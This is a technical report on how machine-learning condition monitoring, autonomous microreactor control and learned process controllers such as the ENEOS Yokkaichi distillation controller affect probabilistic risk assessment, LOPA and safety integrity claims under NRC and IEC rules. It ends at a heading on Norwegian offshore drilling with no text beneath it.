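A planned inspection does less harm than a hidden failure because the plant can choose when to do it. If the pump has a redundant partner, the plant can check that the partner works and avoid taking both out of service at once. Even so, for two pumps that fail independently, two false alarms a year on each pump, each leading to a 24-hour inspection, would roughly double the chance that neither is available, from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. It would be better to shorten the inspection, for example by reviewing the data before anyone disconnects the pump.

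### Failures that give no warning

The assumption that 60% of failures give warning is probably too generous for many standby pumps. Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Dynamic PRA Techniques with Industry-Average Component Performance Data*, examined why motor-driven pumps at US plants fail. By far the most likely failure is failure to start, which has an industry-average probability of 1.36 × 10⁻³. Faulty circuit breakers caused more than 70% of these failures.

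A vibration sensor on the pump would not detect a bad breaker. Even if every other kind of failure gave warning, the sensor could detect at most 30% of failures, and the tool in the example would lower the unavailability only to 0.0028, not counting the effect of false alarms. Monitoring the breaker might be more useful. Yadav and colleagues found that breakers fail more often as they age, and used this trend to raise the pump's failure probability over time. Age is easy to include in a PRA, but it does not show whether a particular old breaker is worn.

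A standby pump vibrates only when it runs. If each monthly test lasts an hour, the monitoring tool has vibration data for about 0.1% of the time, and a fault that develops between tests can disable the pump before vibration data can reveal it. Other measurements, such as oil level or the condition of the motor's insulation, may be available while the pump is idle. The analyst should list the ways the pump can fail and identify which measurement would reveal each one, instead of applying a single warning rate to them all.

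### Monitoring that the data already include

Plants checked vibration, sampled oil and sent operators to listen to pumps long before they had machine learning. Generic failure rates come from plants that did these checks, so the recorded failures are mostly ones the checks missed.

Suppose existing checks already prevent half of the failures that give warning. Without any checks, 60% of failures would give warning, but only 43% of recorded failures do. If the new tool catches and repairs its usual 72% of these, unavailability falls from 0.0036 to 0.0025, rather than to the 0.0020 calculated from the 60% share.

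Even this may be too favorable, because the new tool could mostly detect faults that the old checks would have found. If it catches everything they catch and a little more, the unavailability falls only to 0.0029. The result is the same if the plant drops the old checks when it installs the tool, which is likely, since plants often buy such tools to save labor. The analyst therefore has to know which checks the plant did before and which it will stop doing.

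### A rate that follows the equipment's condition

A PRA with average rates gives a pump the same failure probability whether its bearings are new or nearly worn out. One way to include its condition is a proportional hazard model:

current rate = baseline rate × eʰ,

where *h* is a health index calculated from measurements such as vibration. An index of 0 leaves the rate unchanged, 0.7 doubles it and 2.3 multiplies it by ten.

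The rates for different conditions must still average to the overall rate. Suppose the standby pump's tool is in alarm 1% of the time, and 48% of failures would occur during alarms if nobody acted on them. The failure rate is then 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour during an alarm and 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at other times. An analyst who uses the lower rate when there is no alarm must use the higher one, about 90 times as large, when there is. Knowing the pump's condition improves reliability only when someone acts on it, by repairing the pump or keeping its partner in service.

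In *Scalable Risk-Informed Predictive Maintenance Strategy for Operating Nuclear Power Plants*, Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues (2022) applied the model to real equipment. INL worked with PSEG Nuclear, which owns the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, on the pumps that supply river water to cool the steam condensers. At Salem Unit 1, vibration data showed that a diffuser, the part of the pump that slows and guides the flow, was deteriorating. The health index began to climb after about 200 hours. As it rose, the model predicted more time at reduced power and, eventually, that the unit would lose money without a repair.

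This shows that plant data can be used in such a calculation, but not that the predicted failure rates are right. Data from one deteriorating pump cannot establish how much a given rise in vibration increases the chance of failure. That would take records of many pumps that failed or survived at different values of the index.

The circulating water pumps are good candidates for monitoring because they run continuously and fail fairly often. In the Salem and Hope Creek project, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) put the failure rate of a single pump motor at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in two years. A repair after a failure takes about 56 hours, a planned maintenance job takes about 13, and the repairs account for 96% of the motor's downtime. If a monitoring tool turned 43% of the failures into planned jobs of the usual length, downtime would fall by nearly a third.

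The safety benefit would be much smaller. These pumps are not part of a safety system, and Salem has to shut down only when four of a unit's six pumps are unavailable. The rates Agarwal and colleagues estimated imply fewer than one such shutdown per century at each of the three units. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding operation at reduced power, which accounted for 5.9% of the modeled time at Salem Unit 1 but only 0.3% at Hope Creek.

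*Continuous-Time Markov Chain Model for Risk-Informed Predictive Maintenance and Cost Benefit Analysis*, a May 2026 INL analysis of a circulating pump and motor, concludes that a typical monitoring system would pay for itself if it raised the maintenance rate by 10% to 30%. But this depends on the system's cost and its false alarm rate, which also determined the result for the standby pump.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has extended the work to other equipment. *A Significance of Condition-Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Data-At-Scale* (Yadav, Gribok and Smith, 2018) presents a case study that updates the PRA of the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho using data from its primary coolant pumps. This is closer to a safety application than the work at Salem. *Condition-Based Maintenance of a Circulating Water System* (Godbole, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies machine learning to a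 Canadian plant in collaboration with its owner, Ontario Power Generation. INL's *Intelligent Risk Informed Asset Management Decision Making and Maintenance Optimization* (2025) combines component diagnostics with safety risk to rank possible maintenance actions, and demonstrates the method on a gas-cooled reactor design.

### Enhanced risk monitors

Many plants have a risk monitor, a version of the PRA that they recalculate as equipment goes in and out of service. It treats each component as either available or unavailable. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed an "enhanced" risk monitor that also includes wear. Sensors measure a component's condition, a prognostic algorithm predicts its failure probability over the coming months or years, and the PRA uses the prediction to calculate how the CDF will change (Ramuhalli, Hirt and colleagues, *Prototypic Enhanced Risk Monitor Framework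 and Evaluation*, 2015).

The laboratory tested the idea on a hypothetical plant with two small reactors cooled by liquid metal. *Summary Describing Integration of ERM Methodology into Supervisory Control Framework* (Ramuhalli, Hirt and colleagues, 2016) models one electromagnetic pump with a constant failure rate for nine years. The rate then rises in proportion to the pump's age raised to the power of 3.5, and without maintenance it would reach about 185 times its initial value by year 40. Each maintenance job restores the pump to its condition three years earlier.

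| Condition of the pump | Maintenance | Average CDF per year |
|---|---|---|
| No significant aging | Minimal repairs | 4.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Aging | None | 8.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Aging | Every six years | 4.95 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Faster aging from year 20 | Every six years | 5.86 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Faster aging from year 20 | Every four years from year 20 | 5.48 × 10⁻⁷ |

Regular maintenance lowers the average CDF by 39%, even without monitoring. If the monitor shows that the pump has begun to age faster, the plant can switch from a six-year to a four-year maintenance schedule, which lowers the average CDF by another 6%. The switch matters more than this average suggests, because without it the CDF would exceed the safety limit after year 38, and with it the CDF would stay below the limit for the plant's whole 40-year life.

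In another test, Ramuhalli and colleagues changed the shape of the aging curve and found that the average CDF stayed between 4.13 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.18 × 10⁻⁷ without maintenance. They interpreted this as evidence that small errors in the prognostic algorithm do little harm. But the formula for these curves caps the pump's failure rate at its original baseline, so the test does not cover the severe wear that makes prediction important.

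Both reports used assumed or simulated sensor data and aging curves. The laboratory tried to extract failure rates from the records of older reactors but found the data sparse. In *Enhanced Risk Monitors with Integrated Equipment Condition Assessment*, Ramuhalli, Veeramany and colleagues (2015) also let the uncertainty in the failure probabilities grow by 1% or 5% a year, and concluded that the resulting uncertainty in CDF can affect maintenance decisions. They consider it debatable whether an enhanced monitor would be worth its cost if the predictions are very uncertain. The project produced a working method for including health predictions in a CDF calculation, but the method still needs to be tested on a component with a measured history.

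### Changing when the plant tests and inspects

Monitoring can also let a plant test equipment less often. Under a US program that Ramuhalli and colleagues describe, a plant must still perform its required tests, but it can change the intervals between them through a process that takes risk into account.

In the standby-pump example, a tool that prevented 43% of failures without false alarms would let the plant lengthen the test interval from 720 to about 1,270 hours without increasing unavailability. Testing quarterly (every 2,160 hours) would raise unavailability to 0.0061. If the tool relies on vibration data from test runs, testing less often also gives it less data, so even 1,270 hours could be too long.

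Calibrating instruments offers a larger gain because faults can stay hidden for much longer. Halden's calibration work used what Bye calls "neuro-fuzzy" systems and led to a program called PEANO. The program uses fuzzy clustering to sort the plant's current state into operating regions, and a state can belong partly to more than one region. Neural networks trained on those regions then estimate what each sensor should read from the readings of related sensors. A sensor that departs steadily from its estimate is probably drifting, and plant staff can recalibrate that one instead of every sensor at every refueling.

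Suppose a sensor has a 10⁻⁶ chance per hour of starting to drift, and the plant calibrates it every 18 months. A drift then stays hidden for nine months on average, and the chance of a bad reading at any moment is 0.0066. If a program like PEANO detected 90% of drifts within a day, that chance would fall to about 0.0007. These figures are illustrative and do not cover sensors that drift together from a shared cause.

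EPRI has a well-established model for crediting pipe inspections in risk estimates. It does not use machine learning. If damaged pipes fail at a rate *d* and inspectors find and repair them at a rate *w*, the chance that damage ends in failure is d/(d + w). According to *Traditional Markovian Modeling vs. Cumulative Damage Modeling* (Youngblood and Fleming, 2026), the NRC approved the model and 27 plants have used it to plan inspections. An analyst could represent a monitoring tool as an increase in *w*. If *w* rises from ten times *d* to a hundred times *d*, the chance that damage ends in failure falls from 9% to 1%.

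Youngblood and Fleming also simulated the effect of using monitoring to time inspections. Their component is subject to both steady wear and sudden episodes of stress. With about 80 inspections at random times, nearly 10% of the simulated components failed. When the plant inspected only after the estimated damage had crossed a threshold, about 1% failed, with far fewer inspections.

The simulation assumes that the plant's estimate of the damage is exactly right, as Youngblood and Fleming point out. Without any inspection, all the simulated components failed fairly early. If the monitoring missed the damage in 9% of components, and the plant inspected only when it gave a warning, those components would all fail and the total failing would return to about 10%. A few scheduled inspections would be an inexpensive protection against this.

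### One model watching many pumps

Failures are rare at any one pump, so developers want to learn from many pumps. Agarwal and colleagues use federated learning, which trains a separate model on each pump's data. A central server combines these models into a master model and sends it back to every pump. The plant can then transfer the master model to similar pumps elsewhere with little or no further training.

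A master model can recognize a fault at a pump that has never had that fault. But it will probably miss the same types of fault at every pump, so the PRA needs a single event that represents missed detection at all of them, as it would for the failure of a shared sensor.

How much this matters depends on what else protects the pumps. If one failure in ten disables both pumps of a redundant pair, the chance of losing both this way is 0.1 × 0.0036, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. Monitoring would lower this to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ if each pump had a separate model and a warning at one led engineers to check the other. The figure would be 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ if both pumps had the same model and it always missed the same faults. The difference is small because 40% of the failures give no sign that any model could detect in advance.

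The shared model becomes more dangerous if the plant has relied on it to test less often. If a faulty update stops the model from detecting anything, a plant that kept the original 720-hour tests loses the benefit of the tool, and the chance of losing both pumps returns to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. With 1,270-hour tests, the chance rises to 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than if the plant had never installed the tool. Staggering the updates, so that one pump keeps the old version for a few months, would make such an error easier to notice. The plant could also leave one pump's test interval unchanged as a comparison for judging whether the tool works.

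The NRC has begun to examine machine-learning condition monitoring in a trial safety analysis with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories. According to the agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the laboratories presented the project in September 2025 and a draft report in March 2026.

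## Modeling autonomous control with few or no operators on site

Microreactors are nuclear reactors with outputs from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. The proposed US rule for them, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), lists remote communities, military bases, maritime uses and disaster relief among their possible applications. Some would arrive in one or a few transportable containers and need little construction on site.

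Developers want to run small reactors with fewer people because staff costs do not fall with reactor size. It takes about five people to fill one post around the clock. If each costs $150,000 a year, the post adds about $86 per megawatt-hour at a one-megawatt reactor that always runs at full power, but less than nine cents at a thousand-megawatt plant. If one remote post could supervise ten one-megawatt reactors, its cost would fall to about $9 per megawatt-hour.

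### Automatic, autonomous and remotely supervised control

Automatic control follows a rule that engineers fixed in advance, such as reducing power when the coolant gets too hot. An autonomous system also chooses between courses of action, such as shutting down or continuing at lower power after a pump fails. Remote supervision means that the crew is off site. It doesn't determine how much the machine decides, since a remote crew could operate every control by hand and a fully autonomous reactor could still have a crew on site.

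*Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares two NRC scales. On the scale for AI, algorithms make decisions and operate the plant under human oversight at Level 3 and without relying on people at Level 4. The scale for conventional automation also ends in "autonomous operation", but operators at that level still monitor the plant and provide backup where they can.

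A PRA models operator backup at Level 3 as a recovery action with its own HEP, but it has no such action to include at Level 4. Han and Kim blur this distinction when they recommend maintaining supervisory skills for extreme emergencies at Level 4, because a plant whose safety case depends on those skills is at Level 3.

### From a sensor reading to a passive shutdown

*GURU* (2026) proposes a digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of the real machine, for a microreactor small enough to carry by helicopter. Learned models speed up the work and rank the options, but validated physics calculations determine the decision. The twin is meant to support operation under human supervision.

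A controller built on this principle might regulate power with control drums, which are rotating cylinders with a neutron absorber on one side. It could work like this:

1. Sensors measure neutron levels, temperatures and drum positions.
2. The digital twin uses these readings to estimate conditions that no sensor measures directly, such as the peak fuel temperature.
3. A learned model proposes several drum movements that would meet a new power demand, and ranks them.
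4. A physics model calculates how the highest-ranked movement would affect temperatures and mechanical stress. If the result exceeds a limit, the model tries the next movement. If none is acceptable, the drums stay where they are.
5. A conventional controller turns the drums, using motors with a fixed top speed. A remote supervisor can order a shutdown at any time.
6. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, a separate protection system with its own sensors cuts power to the motors, and springs turn the absorbers toward the core.
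7. If the drums jam, the rising temperature slows the chain reaction, and the remaining heat escapes through the vessel wall.

The physics check in step 4 works only if the physics model starts from the true state of the plant. A drifting temperature sensor would give both models wrong input, and a learned model trained on the same physics code would share that code's errors. The last two steps use neither model, so the safety claim can depend mainly on those steps.

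### Learned control in simulation

Researchers have worked on learned reactor control since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). Early controllers used neural networks and fuzzy logic to adjust power to electricity demand. More recent ones use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Several studies report that these controllers follow power changes more closely than a conventional controller with fixed settings. Better tracking does not show how a controller behaves after a fault.

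Han and Kim cite two simulation studies. Tunkle and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to turn the control drums of a simulated microreactor. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021) tested a "nearly autonomous" management system on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a former sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. In this test, the system was advisory and gave operators recommendations during a loss of coolant flow. *GURU* uses a reference design assembled from published data, not an operating reactor. None of the three projects put a learned controller in charge of a real reactor, so none can provide a failure rate for a PRA.

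### Errors removed and recoveries lost

Taking operators off the site removes from the PRA both their mistakes and their chances to correct other failures. The learned controller adds new initiating events, because a control fault can upset the plant. If a remote crew can intervene, the model must also include events for communication link failures and the crew's errors. Han and Kim recommend checking whether monitoring the AI and intervening have become important human actions.

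This illustrative example counts "uncontrolled upsets", which neither automatic protection nor people bring under control, so that only the passive features remain. Equipment failures cause 0.5 upsets a year. An on-site crew causes another 0.1 by mistake, while a learned controller with no crew on site causes another 0.05. Automatic protection fails once in a thousand upsets. When it does, the on-site crew fails to recover the plant 2% of the time, and the remote crew fails 3% of the time if its link works.

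| Arrangement | Upsets per year | Chance that recovery fails | Uncontrolled upsets per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew on site | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Remote crew, link down 1% of the time | 0.55 | 0.04 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Remote crew, link often lost in storms | 0.55 | 0.083 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No crew | 0.55 | 1 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Without a crew, there are slightly fewer upsets but 46 times as many uncontrolled ones. Even with a perfect controller, there would be 5 × 10⁻⁴ uncontrolled upsets a year, because equipment would still fail and nobody could compensate for a failure of the protection system.

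The third row assumes that storms cause 0.05 upsets per year and cut the link in half of them. Storms then account for 9% of all upsets but 56% of the uncontrolled ones. Multiplying the total upset frequency by the link's average unavailability would miss this, so the analyst should model storms as a separate initiating event.

The comparison changes if the crew can override working protection, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. If an on-site crew did this in 9 out of 10,000 upsets without correcting the mistake, the staffed reactor would have about as many uncontrolled upsets as the unstaffed one. Plant PRAs mostly leave out such errors of commission, so an analyst who starts from an existing model will probably overstate the crew's value.

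Control faults can also disable protection. If one controller fault in a hundred came from a bad sensor that also gave the protection system false readings, these faults would add 5 × 10⁻⁴ uncontrolled upsets a year. That would nearly double the figure for the reactor without a crew, which is a strong reason to give the protection system its own sensors.

### Remote crews and the jobs they cannot do

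A remote crew can send a shutdown command but cannot free a jammed valve. If a fifth of recoveries needed someone at the reactor and nobody could arrive in time, the value in the second row of the table would rise from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

People on site also find faults before an accident. Suppose a valve in the heat-removal system fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The chance that it is broken at any moment is 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ with weekly checks and 0.0044, about 50 times higher, with yearly visits. Remote sensors can reduce this difference, but only for faults they can detect. A PRA that removed the operators' recovery actions but left the equipment data unchanged would leave out this effect.

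The designers also have to decide what the reactor does when the link fails. Shutting down immediately avoids unsupervised operation, but if the link fails 12 times a year, this adds 12 shutdowns a year, each of which requires the heat-removal equipment to work. If the reactor instead waited an hour, and the link returned within that time in 95% of cases, it would add only 0.6 shutdowns a year. Fewer shutdowns would also matter to a remote community that relied on the reactor in winter.

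One operator may also supervise several reactors. Suppose ten reactors each have 0.55 upsets a year, and each upset occupies the operator for four hours. If the upsets are independent, the chance that another reactor needs attention during one of them is about 0.2%. But a faulty software update sent to all ten could upset them at the same time. If such updates caused 1% of upsets, they would produce more overlapping demands than coincidence would. The analyst should therefore model the fleet as a whole, with one event for the faulty update and a higher HEP for an operator who faces several upsets at once.

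### US staffing rules in late 2026

The NRC (2026) announced Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, on March 25, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* reports that the rules are optional and took effect on April 29. Part 53 classifies a plant as "self-reliant-mitigation" if it does not need people to control an accident, and as "interaction-dependent" otherwise (eCFR, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, 2026).

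eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets five tests for the self-reliant class:

- The plant must meet its safety criteria without human action to mitigate an accident.
- The PRA, other systematic risk evaluations or both must show that the plant meets the criteria for the analyzed events without such action.
- The assignment of safety functions to people and equipment must not rely on credited human action.
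- Credible human errors must not disable the safety features, and equipment failures must not credibly require manual operation.
- Adequate defense in depth must not depend on important human actions.

For the reactor in the example, the analyst would have to assume that nobody recovers the plant, as in the last row of the table, and show that the passive features are sufficient. The fourth test also covers errors of commission, since the design has to prevent credible ones from disabling the safety features. The analyst therefore doesn't have to estimate how often a crew would make them.

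eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) requires even a self-reliant plant to have enough operators to monitor fueled reactors continually and maintain responsibility for the plant at all times. They must receive plant data and be able to send staff promptly and to start a shutdown immediately "from their location". That wording allows a control center away from the reactor. The operators work under a general license, which eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) establishes for this class of plant. An interaction-dependent plant needs individually licensed operators and senior operators, and the owner must justify their numbers with human factors analyses.

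Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), the owner may let only licensed operators manipulate the controls, apart from a separate exception. But a plant may automatically adjust its output to outside demand, which the older rules do not allow, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). An operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits must be able to refuse unsafe demands. This wording appears to let the same automated system both follow and refuse demands. If that system were a learned controller, one fault could defeat both functions, and the PRA should represent that fault as a single event.

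These staffing provisions do not distinguish learned controllers from other automation. In a 2024 review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, the NRC found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might benefit from clearer guidance.

On May 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a second set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risk. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) explains that the current licensing frameworks do not suit the rapid deployment of many such reactors. Part 57 would be an optional alternative to the existing rules for reactors that meet its entry criteria.

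Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could propose off-site or autonomous operation. They could also propose their own fitness-for-duty programs where operator action is not critical to safety. The NRC would use targeted inspections instead of full-time resident inspectors. Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator might oversee a fleet. The details were still open to change, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists remote and autonomous operation among the subjects the NRC sought comments on.

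An executive order set November 23, 2026 as the deadline for the final Part 57 rule. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described another rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under that order, which suggests that Part 57 was still a proposal. Whether the NRC met the deadline is unconfirmed, and the final text may differ from the May version.

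### Whether the controller's reliability matters

Some reactors can shut themselves down, which is the best argument for worrying less about the controller. On April 3, 1986, engineers at Experimental Breeder Reactor II switched off the main coolant pumps at full power, with the automatic shutdown disabled. As the reactor heated up, its materials expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the power fell without damage to the fuel. In a second test that day, they cut off the normal removal of heat, with the same result.

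If passive features like these failed in one of every 10,000 uncontrolled upsets, the example reactor without a crew would have a serious accident about once in 18 million years. A crew on site would make the frequency 46 times lower, but the difference would hardly matter because both frequencies are so small.

This result holds only if the controller cannot defeat the passive features. The 1986 tests involved loss of cooling and did not include a controller that wrongly turned drums or withdrew rods. If one controller fault in a thousand raised the power too far or too fast for the passive features to handle, before the protection system could act, the reactor would have 5 × 10⁻⁵ serious accidents a year from this cause alone. That is about 900 times the previous total.

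The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that applying rules for large plants to small, low-consequence reactors may add cost and delay without improving safety to match. It traces the proposed rule to decades of experience with university and research reactors. That experience is relevant to small, low-consequence reactors but much less so to unattended operation, because university and research reactors normally run with licensed operators present. The institute also warns that the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation will help determine whether the rule succeeds.

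Bye believes that people will always have a role in round-the-clock safety, because some design assumptions will prove wrong and unforeseen events will keep occurring. Bye cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of the danger of trusting technology and ignoring people's role. AI could add to the problem if engineers use it to design plants and its mistaken assumptions leave hidden faults for operators to handle.

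A PRA cannot settle this argument, because it includes only the failures analysts have thought of. But operators can also make unforeseen mistakes, and a remote supervisor who rarely has to act may take over too late. Bye's argument is therefore a stronger case for keeping people who have good information, regular practice and enough time to act than for keeping someone on duty at every reactor.

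Bye suggests that full autonomy might be acceptable for nuclear batteries in satellites, an underground plant in a remote place or a reactor on the moon, depending on the worst-case consequences. Bye expects ordinary industrial plants to keep needing human oversight. Part 57 would rely less on distance, since it could allow reactors within population centers if they met the entry criteria. Relying less on distance is reasonable if the worst accident the applicant analyzes includes both the worst equipment failure and the worst action the controller could take.

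Before anyone knows how often the controller fails, developers can calculate the largest and fastest drum movement that the motors and mechanical stops allow, then check whether the passive features can handle it. If the passive features can, an unreliable controller mainly affects the owner's electricity sales. Otherwise, the developer has to limit the movement or show that the controller and protection system are reliable enough to prevent it.

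The value of an on-site crew depends largely on how long the reactor can stay safe without help. If it can stay safe for a week, a repair crew two days away could still carry out most of the recoveries that an on-site crew would have made. If it can stay safe for only eight hours, that crew would arrive too late, leaving only the recoveries that don't need a person at the reactor.

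## Machine learning in chemical and offshore process control

A machine-learning program has controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant since 2022, so the process industries have practical experience with learned control that microreactor developers lack. The process industries also often use a simpler risk model than a full PRA. In that model, a simple calculation shows how a less reliable controller makes accidents more frequent, even if the safety equipment stays the same.

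### Layer of protection analysis

Several companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and it came into general use after a textbook appeared in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, estimate that analysts have probably performed several million of these analyses. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, such as a failed level controller and an overflowing tank, and calculates

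accident frequency = frequency of the cause × chance that the first safeguard fails × chance that the second fails, and so on.

This is a single path through an event tree. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of the cause and of one another. Otherwise, according to Bridges and colleagues, the analyst has to use a fault tree or event tree.

A safeguard must also be complete. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, UK guidance written after a fuel tank at Buncefield overflowed and exploded in 2005, requires each safeguard to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm therefore counts as a safeguard only when combined with an operator who responds and a valve that stops the flow.

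Bridges and colleagues complain that many analysts take failure probabilities from a published list without checking them at the plant. Company studies of pressure relief valves, for example, found that the valve itself failed in 0.1% to 2% of cases. But the chance that someone had left an adjacent hand valve closed was 1% to 4%, even where a tag marked the hand valve as sealed open.

### Safety integrity levels

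IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its required safety functions under stated conditions and within a stated time, as quoted in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. Safety integrity has four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and the software company itemis lists the limits for each.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand, for a function that rarely has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for one that acts often or continuously |
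|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures apply to random hardware failures. According to itemis, probability is not a meaningful measure of mistakes in a specification or in software, so the standard controls these mistakes by setting requirements for how developers work at each level. A neural network that answered correctly in 99.5% of tests would therefore not qualify for SIL 2 on that evidence.

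A function's calculated SIL can also be higher than its real one. Bridges and colleagues point out that the usual calculation covers only the instruments and omits people forgetting to switch a function back on after maintenance. If a shutdown function has a calculated failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) but staff leave it bypassed 1% of the time, its true failure probability is about 0.0105 (SIL 1).

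### The limit on claims for ordinary control systems

A plant's ordinary control system keeps levels, temperatures and flows where the operators want them. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, limits the reliability an owner can claim for such a system if it wasn't designed and managed as a safety system. Under the UK guidance, the owner can claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is just outside the range for SIL 1. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the same figure. The limit covers the whole system, including any control work that operators do by hand.

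The analyst may assume a worse rate but not a better one, even if the plant's records look better. One reason is that owners may change an ordinary control system without the checks required for a safety system. Retraining a learned controller could easily be such a change.

At the limit, a controller has 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 = 0.088 dangerous failures a year, or about one every 11 years. The table compares it with a learned controller that fails three times as often. Both have a separate shutdown function that fails once in 100 demands, and the last column adds an independent alarm to which operators fail to respond one time in ten.

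| Controller | Dangerous failures per year | Accidents per year with the shutdown function | Accidents per year with the alarm as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 0.088 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three times the limit | 0.26 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The learned controller triples the accident frequency even though both safeguards are unchanged. For a tank overflow that could kill up to 50 people, the UK guidance treats frequencies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ a year as tolerable if the owner has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. With both safeguards, the accident frequency is within that range for the conventional controller but above it for the learned one.

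A LOPA might not show the difference. Bridges and colleagues describe its results as order-of-magnitude approximations, and both 0.088 and 0.26 are closer to 0.1 than to 1 on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who rounded both to 0.1 would conclude that the two controllers were equally safe.

### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant is at the Yokkaichi works of ENEOS Materials in Japan. The control-system maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm in 2018, according to Yokogawa (2022). The controller adjusts the process directly, unlike the AI adviser in the formaldehyde-plant experiment.

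The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not fully solved the problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes how the companies introduced the replacement:

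1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the program on it by reinforcement learning.
2. They checked its control actions, and returned it to training if they could not explain its behavior or see a clear energy benefit.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The program then controlled the column directly, within fixed limits. The existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed in place, and operators could switch it off.

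From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS would formally adopt it, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years.

Control Global's account comes from Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, so the vendor, Yokogawa, is not the only source for the figures. But Sakura was speaking at a Yokogawa conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the article. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* attributes the results to the two companies and cites a Yokogawa consultant for the program's continued use. The dates and the continued operation are well supported. The companies measured the 40% saving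 themselves, and it does not show how the program would compare with a better conventional controller.

For a LOPA, the comparison with the operators is more important. Adjusting the valves every 15 minutes means about 35,000 rounds of adjustment a year. A dangerous mistake in one round in 400,000 would put manual control at the IEC 61511 limit. The program may therefore have made the column safer, but neither company has published dangerous failure rates for the program or the operators.

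Four years without trouble is too short to show that a controller's dangerous failure rate is within the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Four years of continuous running is about 35,000 hours. A controller exactly at the limit would have a 70% chance of running that long without a dangerous failure, and one that failed three times as often would have a 35% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, ENEOS would need about 34 years without a dangerous failure.

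Sakura reports no "model-related problems", but there may still have been failures. Bridges and colleagues warn that plant staff often do not count a failure that someone found and corrected before it caused a problem. For example, if one of the fixed limits stopped the program from opening a valve too far, a LOPA should count that as a failure of the program and a success for the limit.

Another example comes from the NRC's 2024 regulatory conference. Bye describes a learned controller that regulated a tank's level at a chemical plant, where a conventional controller would not work, and reports that once trained it "worked perfectly". Bye gives no operating hours, failure counts or conditions. The session listing, NRC's *The Future of Nuclear*, lists the chemical industry speaker as Elbert van de Bijl, a marketing director at Yokogawa's American subsidiary. Because of this connection to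 Yokogawa, the example is not independent support for the results at Yokkaichi, and it may describe the same project.

### Drilling and production off Norway

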